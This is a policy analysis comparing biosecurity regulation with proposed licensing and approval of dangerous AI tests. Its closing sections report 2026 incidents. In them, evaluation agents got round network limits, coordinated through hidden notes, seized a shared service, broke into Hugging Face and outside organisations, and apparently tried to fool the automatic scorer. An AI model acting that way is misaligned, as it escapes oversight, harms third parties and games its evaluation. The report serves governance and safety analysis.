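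Both exemptions have critics. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, cites a warning that an unregistered diagnostic laboratory could be holding a Tier 1 agent without proper containment or security. A laboratory with an excluded strain could likewise give unvetted people access. The concern about hospitals has some support, since unregistered laboratories reported most of the accidental releases in 2024. Still, requiring every hospital to register in case a patient arrives with plague would be very expensive and might discourage hospitals from testing for it.

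### Gaps in the list

Genetic modification does not take an agent off the list. A modified Ebola virus is still a select agent, and so is genetic material that can produce infectious Ebola virus. But the list does not generally cover dangerous organisms that someone builds from an unlisted one. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, so a laboratory could in principle make it deadlier without having to register. One exception is adding virulence genes from the original SARS virus, a combination that officials listed in 2021.

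The government must review the list at least every two years, but changing it can take much longer. In March 2020, CDC asked for comments on dropping three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a disease antibiotics can treat. It proposed the change in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), and the new list took effect in January 2025. Strong opposition did not cause the delay, since 286 of the 335 comments on the first notice supported removing one of the species to make research on livestock vaccines and diagnostics easier.

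The list also works only if laboratories know what they have. CDC counted at least 100 cases since 2003 in which an institution discovered a select agent it was not registered to hold. Many of the samples had nobody assigned to look after them and came from studies by people who had since left. Some had obsolete names, and others had sat unused since decades before the rules existed. In 2014 workers clearing out a government storage room in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

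The count includes only material that somebody found and reported. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal for a separate form to report such discoveries. The form would help officials see how the discoveries happen, but it would not locate the remaining vials.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more broadly that the structure of US biosecurity governance leaves it unable to detect or respond to some kinds of threat.

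### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the letters. He was an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and held a security clearance. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

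The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work in 2011. Its committee found the genetic evidence consistent with a link between the letters and a flask of spores that Ivins controlled, but found that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his behaviour during the investigation.

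If the FBI was right, the 2001 anthrax attacker was someone the government had already cleared. The select agent checks did not exist then, and they probably would not have stopped him, because he had no criminal record. He kept working with anthrax for years after the checks began. A panel of mostly psychiatric experts that studied his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known about it. The 2012 suitability rules for Tier 1 agents address this weakness, but they still rely on the person or a colleague to report problems.

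If the FBI was wrong, the sender remains unknown and the case is much weaker evidence about vetting. Either way, only a limited number of laboratories held the strain of the spores, so an insider at one of them was a likely source.

### Canada's licence

Canada regulates a much wider range of work than the United States. Anderson-Samways and Acharya explain that Canadian laboratories need a licence for controlled activities with human pathogens or toxins, including research on newly engineered ones. To get a licence, an institution must assess the risks of its research and plan how to control them, from project design to the use of results. A Canadian laboratory that plans to make an unlisted virus more dangerous therefore has to deal with the regulator, while an American laboratory might not.

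Canada also keeps a short list of "security sensitive" agents that are subject to stricter rules. These agents account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work that Canada regulates. It bans the smallpox virus altogether. This combination lets officials apply fixed precautions to well-known dangers and use their judgement for the rest.

A risk-based licence is only as reliable as the risk assessment behind it. Experts disagree about how dangerous a virus would be before anyone has made it, and the institution that writes the first assessment wants the project to go ahead. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer the Canadian system because of its design, but they do not measure whether it has prevented more accidents or misuse.

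Britain similarly requires a risk assessment before genetic modification work begins. Its rules may not cover attempts to change a virus by passing it repeatedly through animals. Even a risk-based law can miss dangerous work if it defines the work by technique.

### The first full comparison with AI

*Catching bugs* was the first full comparison between the select agent rules and possible rules for AI. Anderson-Samways and Acharya combined published evidence with interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme for years. One of them had since become a senior official at a high-containment laboratory, so she had experience of the rules at both the CDC and a regulated laboratory.

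All three thought registration worked. One former inspector said that some laboratories never got approval. The official at the high-containment laboratory agreed that registration was necessary, but one of her researchers faced a year's wait for it. She worried that such delays could hold back work on defences. Another interviewee knew a professor who avoided select agents because of the paperwork. Studies of the wider effect on research give mixed results.

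This is fairly thin evidence that the programme makes people safer. Three former officials of a regulator are likely to think well of it. The study also cites about ten registrations that officials had suspended or revoked by 2016. These show that inspectors found serious violations, but not that they prevented an outbreak. The study acknowledges that some of its lessons for AI do not rest on evidence from the programme.

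Its main lesson is that a government can license research before there is any product. Most licences apply when a company wants to sell something, but a pathogen is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has it, and a thief could steal an AI model before its release. The study recommends limiting licensing to the riskiest models to avoid stifling other research or entrenching the largest companies. It also recommends combining fixed checklists with case-by-case judgement, and keeping some tests secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

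The study also cites a 2010 National Research Council report on whether officials could replace the list with predictions from an organism's genetic sequence. The council thought it would be many decades before such predictions were reliable enough for regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspected that predicting a model's abilities might be just as hard, and suggested that developers might have to pause if nobody could tell whether the risk was acceptable.

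Some of this has changed since December 2023. The study expressed doubt that governments could hire enough AI experts, but AISI, then only weeks old, has since built its own cyber ranges and tested models without safeguards on them. In the United States, the July 2026 gain-of-function policy narrowed the gap for engineered pathogens by covering unlisted organisms, though mainly in federally funded research.

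The study also suggested that strict rules for AI research might have to wait for an alarming event. The first select agent rules followed the case of Larry Wayne Harris, who had obtained plague bacteria by post, and Congress extended them after the attacks of 2001. The escape from OpenAI's cyber test in July 2026 was alarming, but no government has responded by requiring a licence for such tests.

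### Finding out only by testing

Unlike a university ordering anthrax, an AI developer that has just trained a model does not know whether it has something comparably dangerous. To find out, it has to run the tests that a licence would cover, often with the safeguards off. A rule requiring a licence for any model able to help build a biological weapon would therefore take effect only after the hazardous work had begun.

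Naming dangerous models on a list would not solve this. The list would always be late, and if changing it took nearly five years, as it did for *Brucella*, most of the models on it would be obsolete. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, because someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to better tools, so officials could list a model as safe and be wrong within months.

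The trigger could instead be something the developer knows before testing. Computing power is one candidate, but better training methods can make a small new model as capable as a large old one. The results of the developer's previous model are probably a better guide. If that model came close to a danger threshold, the developer could treat its successor as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. This would not work for a company with no earlier model.

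A regulator could also list the activities that require registration. A developer may not know how much virology its model has learned, but it knows when it is removing the model's refusals or training it further on the subject. This approach would be closer to the Canadian licence than to the American list, and it would cover hazardous work even on a model that turned out to be harmless. Testers of weak models could face a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

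The exemption for hospitals may suit the first tests of an AI model better than registration does. A hospital laboratory doesn't know what is in a blood sample until it tests it, so the law lets it test first and sets deadlines only afterwards. An AI developer also doesn't know what its first tests will find. It could run them under basic precautions, then have a short deadline to report a dangerous result and move the model into a more secure environment.

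The comparison with a hospital is limited because a hospital has no reason to keep a plague sample, whereas a dangerous model may be a company's most valuable product. Unlike a hospital, which didn't make the plague, the developer chose to train the model and could have prepared for a bad result, so a regulator could reasonably expect more of it from the start.

Developers could also lose track of their models, as biologists lost track of unlabelled vials. A research group may save many versions of a model and forget some of them when people leave. An old helpful-only version could then remain on a neglected server.

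### AI companies as licensors

AI companies already decide which outsiders may use their most dangerous products. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave access to large partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic chose the participants and set the purpose, much as a licensing authority would.

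OpenAI's scheme, launched in February 2026, reaches many more defenders than Anthropic's programme did. Security professionals who verify their identity can get help with cyber tasks that OpenAI's models might otherwise refuse, and companies can apply for whole teams. In April, OpenAI added a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work, for users who pass further checks. However, verifying someone's identity does not show what they will do with the model.

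In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a framework for managed access to AI tools that help design or analyse biological material. Developers would match access to each tool's potential for misuse and check the users of the riskiest tools. Many of these tools come from university groups, which may lack the staff and money to vet everyone who asks for access.

One way to save that effort is to rely on checks others have already done. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has raised the possibility of requiring biosafety certification for entry. A certified institution has at least shown an outside body that it can manage dangerous material, and an AI company could confirm the certificate quickly. But the ability to handle germs safely doesn't show good intentions, as the anthrax case suggests. The requirement would also exclude computational biologists who have no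 laboratory, including some with the best reasons to use the tools.

AI companies' access schemes lack several features of a public licence. An American laboratory that loses its registration can appeal in writing within 30 days, and a person refused access has 180 days. A customer turned away by an AI company has no comparable legal right. The company cannot search the FBI's records or ask an intelligence agency about an applicant. It may also want the applicant's business, or see the applicant as a competitor. But a company can set up a scheme in weeks and change it when a new model comes out. It can also watch how people use their access, which a government inspector cannot easily do.

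The Mythos programme soon showed that access through other organisations is hard to control, even when the main partners are carefully selected. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

The select agent rules address this problem by defining access broadly to include contractors as well as staff. An equivalent rule for AI would cover every vendor employee whose login could reach the restricted model. That list might be long, but a company that made it would at least know how many people it was trusting.

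### Vetting the labs' own staff

Much less is public about the employees who work with helpful-only models. The leading AI companies publish test results and describe some of their security measures, but none appears to publish how it screens these staff, how many there are or how many it has turned down. The companies may well run background checks, as many large employers do, but outsiders can't tell whether they screen someone who tests a model's knowledge of pathogens more closely than someone who works on billing.

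Most of what the companies do publish is about protecting model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to weights, which makes theft by one person harder. But the new standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Protecting weights also does little to stop an employee who is allowed to query a helpful-only model from copying down its answers.

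More is known about how government testers are vetted. AISI's job notices have required a criminal record check and basic security clearance, with higher clearance for some posts. These requirements give the public a minimum standard to examine, though they do not prove that AISI's staff are more trustworthy than a company's. Ivins had a security clearance too. A company could publish its own requirements without revealing anything useful to a thief.

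## How single experiments are approved in advance

A laboratory registered to work with a select agent still needs separate approval for some experiments, because they could make a dangerous organism more dangerous. In the United States, two sets of rules govern this approval. The select agent rules cover a short list of experiments in any registered laboratory, while the funding rules cover a much wider range of work but apply mainly to research the federal government pays for.

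### Restricted experiments

A university registered to test an anthrax vaccine needs separate approval before it makes anthrax bacteria resistant to a standard antibiotic. This is one of three kinds of "restricted experiment". The others are making DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal toxins, and building hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. A laboratory also needs approval to keep the products of such an experiment, so it can't avoid the rule by acquiring a resistant strain from someone else.

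Officials had prevented about ten restricted experiments by late 2021, which is few for a programme almost two decades old. The count leaves out experiments that nobody submitted, and scientists who expect a refusal may never apply. In the 2000s, a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made antibiotic-resistant *Brucella* without approval, and federal officials found out only afterwards.

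The rule can also hinder routine genetics. When biologists insert a gene into bacteria, they often add a drug-resistance gene as well, then apply the drug so that only the bacteria that took up the new DNA survive. In the two species that cause melioidosis and glanders, both select agents, this ordinary step may need federal approval. *Antimicrobial Drug–Selection Markers for Burkholderia pseudomallei and B. mallei*, a 2008 article, pointed out that officials had published no list of the drugs and resistance genes they had approved. It warned that such problems could drive existing researchers out of the field and discourage new ones.

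### From bird flu to a funding ban

The original list of restricted experiments did not include making a virus spread more easily. This became a public issue in 2011 because two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Ferrets' airways resemble those of humans, and H5N1 rarely spreads between people, so the work showed which mutations health officials might watch for. It also produced a virus that could have been disastrous outside the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the wider use of the term "gain of function" to these projects.

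In autumn 2014 the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. A framework adopted in 2017 ended the pause and required a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

NIH had referred only four projects to the panel by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Three became acceptable after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. Over much of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents covered by a separate policy on dual-use research, meaning work whose results someone could readily misuse.

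None of the four projects the panel reviewed went ahead unchanged, so it is a little harsh to say that the panel let almost everything through, as critics did according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The more serious complaint is that so few projects reached the panel. It never examined the coronavirus experiments that NIH had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH maintained did not meet the definition. Whether or not NIH was right, it was both funding the research and deciding whether anyone else would review it.

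In 2022 the government's biosecurity advisory board discussed wider rules. It also considered the risk from software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The policy that followed in May 2024 covered two categories, dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. NIH explained that the first category now included all select agents and most other high-risk pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

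The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order for its replacement the day before. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH began suspending or ending existing projects and refused to consider requests for exceptions, so a researcher who thought officials had misjudged a project's importance had no way to get it exempted.

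### The policy of July 2026

The policy that the United States Government adopted on 20 July 2026 applies to work with any biological agent, whether or not it appears on a list. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
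- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy losses to farming or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Without this second test, the definition would cover much of ordinary microbiology, such as adapting a virus to grow in mice, which changes the range of species it infects.

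The ban applies where the risk of such an outcome is "substantial". A project with only the potential for such an outcome can still receive funding after review. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figures for these levels, so two careful reviewers could classify the same experiment differently.

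Suppose a university team wants NIH money to learn how a flu virus might become resistant to a new drug. The lead researcher must first decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the work might meet one, the university's review committee helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the team applies. Committee members cannot have a stake in the project. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

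If NIH is interested, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it doesn't become dangerous gain-of-function research, perhaps by using a weakened strain. Better locks and protective suits alone are not enough. NIH then sends both documents to a single national review body, whose members cover fields from microbiology to law enforcement and must have no conflicts of interest. The body should give its advice within 90 days where feasible, but NIH makes the decision.

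Agencies can ask for a faster review, with a target of 30 days, if a project's likely benefits exceed its risks and it either responds to a declared health or farming emergency or is critical to national security. They must first consult the White House science office and the national security adviser. The faster review doesn't expressly lift the ban.

Once the project has funding, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly starts to look like a product of dangerous gain-of-function research, the team must stop and report it within 24 hours.

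A researcher who attests that a project raises no concern avoids most of this process. Funding agencies are supposed to catch mistakes, and the national body may audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, but there is no minimum, so it could audit none. But a researcher or institution that makes a false attestation can lose the same funding and eligibility as one that fails to recognise and report dangerous work. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to triple damages under the False Claims Act if they knowingly lie.

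### Private money and computer models

A university that takes federal life sciences money must check all its biological research, whoever pays for it. Each year it must report any privately funded work that meets either definition, though the ban doesn't cover that work. An institution without federal funding has no duty under the policy. Officials encourage it to adopt similar checks and warn that not doing so could affect its chances of getting federal money later.

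The policy doesn't cover purely computational work, even when the government funds it, unless a foreign party of concern is involved. The review rules apply once a team proposes to make a computer-designed agent that meets one of the definitions. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are combining.

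There is a reasonable case for requiring approval only for laboratory work. Many designs would fail in a living cell, a computer file cannot infect anyone, and a ban on hazardous computation could halt much useful vaccine and drug research. But a design that does work can spread without being built in the laboratory that produced it. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it got out, yet the computational exemption leaves such knowledge unreviewed until someone applies for funding to build the organism.

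### Objections, replies and delays

Even some supporters of tighter rules think the wording is poor. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks officials intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous and that the penalty for violations is high. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts had also complained that the 2025 order was vaguely worded.

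The projects that NIH has already paused give this criticism some weight. A Chinese translation of Reardon's article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that NIH paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Other paused projects studied antibodies without using the pathogens directly. These pauses came from the 2025 order, and reviewers could let many of the projects resume under the newer policy's test of serious consequences. Gronvall's deeper objection would remain. Researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict what it will produce, and the policy can punish them for failing to recognise a danger as well as for hiding one.

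The policy is also unclear about whether a large enough benefit takes a project outside the ban. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh the value of medical countermeasures against possible harm. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today what gap another oversight committee would fill (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

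The best answer to Doran is the record of the 2017 panel, which depended on NIH to send it projects. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that funding agencies will no longer review the projects they fund. The US government has also replied that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and HHS says it will keep supporting work on vaccines and treatments. Those assurances will mean little to a tuberculosis researcher until reviewers start approving projects.

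Experts disagree about how much the country loses by stopping this research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one expert was convinced the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

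Implementation has been slow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) provides for lifting the suspension once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. The review body was due in October. The policy gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. As of December 2026, only the first date has passed, and some of the suspended teams have waited well over a year.

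### Is elicitation gain-of-function research?

Rules for research on biological agents do not legally apply to AI models, but the distinction between studying a danger and creating a worse one could still help decide which AI tests need approval in advance.

Questioning a released model mostly measures properties it already has, much as a biologist might measure how deadly a natural strain is. One exception is searching for jailbreaks, because a tester who finds a reliable one hasn't changed the model but has learned a way past its defences that would work for other people too. The closest match in biology is discovering a mutation that defeats a vaccine, where the knowledge may be more dangerous than the sample.

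Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model either, and the new hazard is in the transcripts.

A helpful-only model is harder to classify. Refusal training restrains abilities the model has already learned, so a version without it resembles the original strain of a virus, while the refusal-trained version resembles the weakened strain used in a vaccine. Working with the original strain isn't gain-of-function research, although it requires stronger laboratory security. Training the refusals out of a finished model is more like restoring a weakened strain's virulence, which brings the strain back under the select agent rules.

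Fine-tuning a model for a harmful task comes closest to gain-of-function research if it gives the model a new skill rather than revealing one it already had. Testers may be unable to tell which happened. The biological definition covers research that seeks a dangerous outcome, whether or not it succeeds. Applying the same rule to AI would avoid this problem, because a reviewer can usually tell from the plan what a training run is meant to achieve.

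The rest of the definition fits AI poorly because it also covers work with a substantial risk of an unintended dangerous outcome, which could include training almost any leading model. A company that trains a model to write better software, for example, will probably also make it better at breaking into software. A regulator that adopted the whole definition would have to approve ordinary product development, but covering only deliberate attempts would miss many of the most dangerous models.

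### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, used machine learning to propose new drugs. Its software normally avoided molecules that a model predicted would be toxic. While preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons control, the company's researchers made the software favor such molecules instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be deadlier still. Urbina and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) and withheld some of the details.

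Nobody made any of the molecules, and many of the predictions may have been wrong. Turning a design into a weapon also takes chemicals, equipment and skill. Still, known nerve agents appeared among the designs, which suggests the software was finding real poisons as well as errors.

The researchers approved the experiment themselves, and no law required them to ask anyone else. The July 2026 policy would not have changed this, because the work was purely computational and concerned chemicals rather than biological agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits in kilograms did not apply either, because the experiment produced no chemicals.

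Before the experiment, a reviewer could have asked whether the talk needed 40,000 molecules or whether a few dozen would have made the same point. The reviewer could also have asked who would be able to open the file, when the company would delete it, and how much of the method it would publish. These questions would have taken an afternoon and would probably not have stopped the work. Urbina and colleagues recognised that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again, so the reviewer would also have had to decide whether the warning justified the publicity.

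Most of the hazard here came from the list. An approval rule that applied only to training a more dangerous model might not have covered it, which is one reason some researchers want separate security tiers for the most dangerous biological data.

### OpenAI's worst-case model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it wanted to know what a determined attacker could do with them. Anyone would be able to download and alter the model, and the company could not recall the weights afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker by training the model to stop refusing requests, then training it to perform as well as they could manage in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking exercises.

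The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the original weights in August 2025. OpenAI did not publish the altered version.

OpenAI itself decided to run the study. Its internal safety advisers reviewed the results and three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, but no outside body had the power to refuse permission. The study was careful, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, so an outside reviewer with that power might have been useful.

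Such a reviewer could have asked who would have access to the altered weights, when OpenAI would destroy them, and what score would make the researchers stop training, since continuing past a danger threshold might create a model more dangerous than the decision required. The choice of o3 as a yardstick also deserved scrutiny, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and withdraw the model if something went wrong, but could do neither with published weights. The "worst case" was only the worst that one team could produce with mid-2025 methods, and an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better ones.

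If the July 2026 policy had applied to AI models, the study probably could not have been approved, because its whole aim was to make a model more dangerous. If only the study had been banned, OpenAI could still have published the weights, but it would have known less about the risk. The older approach to restricted experiments, in which officials can approve dangerous work with conditions, suits this kind of test better.

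The argument for approval is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because outsiders are almost certain to try the same training. Biologists can rarely be so sure that a danger they create would arise anyway, and one of GAO's experts objected that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never occur in nature. A similar objection applies to a closed AI model, whose fine-tuned version may exist only because the developer made it. The developer could answer that a thief might steal the weights and do the same training, but a reviewer could fairly ask how likely that is and whether testing a helpful-only version would be enough.

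## How dangerous work is contained and accidents are reported

A reviewer who approves a dangerous experiment also has to decide where it can safely take place. Biologists have four standard levels of containment, and American laboratories must tell the government when a select agent gets past the barriers. AI developers have no common scale for containment. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models under test had broken into real organisations' computers.

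### The four biosafety levels

CDC and NIH describe the levels in a joint manual. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical agent | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could cause splashes or fine droplets |
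| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open handling inside cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone, decontamination of everything that leaves |

The choice of biosafety level depends first on how ill the agent makes people, whether it spreads through the air, and whether doctors can treat it. It also depends on the procedure. A hospital laboratory can test a patient's blood for anthrax at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the bacteria in bulk, or does anything likely to put spores into the air, should work at level 3.

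The manual is only advice, but the select agent rules give it some force. A registered laboratory's biosafety plan must match the risk of the agent and its intended use. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 77% of registered institutions had approval for level 3 work in 2024, and only eight had approval for level 4.

### Reporting a theft, loss or release

Anyone who discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent must notify the programme immediately and file a written report within seven days. This duty also covers unregistered hospital laboratories. Thefts and losses must also be reported to the police or the FBI, even if the missing material is later found.

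A needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet counts as a release even if nothing leaves the building, so the programme receives reports of many small failures that hurt nobody.

Laboratories filed 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine of losses and none of thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor records, such as a vial that staff had used up without updating the inventory. Registered institutions reported 83 of the releases and unregistered ones reported 190. Laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people, 876 of them at unregistered sites, where staff may open a sample before they know what it contains. None of the 945 fell ill.

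Since the programme began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories. That is a good record, but it depends on laboratories noticing their own accidents, and two cases involving anthrax show how long that can take.

### Live anthrax in samples labelled dead

Laboratories often kill anthrax bacteria before passing them to colleagues who work at a lower biosafety level, because dead bacteria need little containment. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid for this purpose. Staff checked a sample after 24 hours, saw no growth and sent the material to other CDC laboratories. A week later someone noticed bacteria growing on the test plates, which were still in the incubator.

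The CDC announced that about 75 of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax. Many took antibiotics, and nobody fell ill. In its own review, the agency judged it very unlikely that anyone had breathed in spores, but found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had relied on an unproven method of killing anthrax spores.

The second accident lasted much longer. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to laboratories that used them to develop detectors and tests. In May 2015, a company in Maryland found that its sample, which was supposed to be dead, could still grow. GAO later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax from Dugway to 194 laboratories and contractors worldwide between 2004 and 2015. Again, nobody fell ill. A Pentagon review found that Dugway had tested too little of each batch to detect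 a few surviving spores.

The reporting duty begins only when someone discovers a release, so it did not stop these shipments. A customer's test exposed a mistake that Dugway's own tests had missed for over a decade. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents and to keep a certificate for each treated sample.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

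In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each attempt at the evaluation used an agent, a copy of a model that works through a task with software tools. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first warning signs appeared two months earlier.

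| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get round their network limits and begin leaving one another notes on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and at about this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents in ExploitGym runs take administrator control of the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
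| 4–6 July | The service crashes; staff find the takeover, rebuild the service and report the flaw to its supplier |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data |
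| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the shared service, which supplied their test machines with software. Once outside, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

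OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI's products receive, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for less of it.

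The test itself made matters worse because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation nonprofit METR with the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers to steal, but METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

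On 27 June and 7 July, OpenAI missed its best chances to prevent the break-in. The on-call team knew on 27 June that agents were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but let the run continue. In early July, staff fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the tests within two days, but agents found another way out almost immediately. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages. It accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

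Even the alert on 19 July came from an investigation into agents running a different internal model, which had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Investigators found the stolen Hugging Face passwords while looking into that activity.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment give these dates:

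| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, which Anthropic does not discover until August |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reports in July |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing contractor and begins contacting the three affected organisations |
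| 30 July | It tells the public |
| August | It finds the January incident while collecting records for METR |

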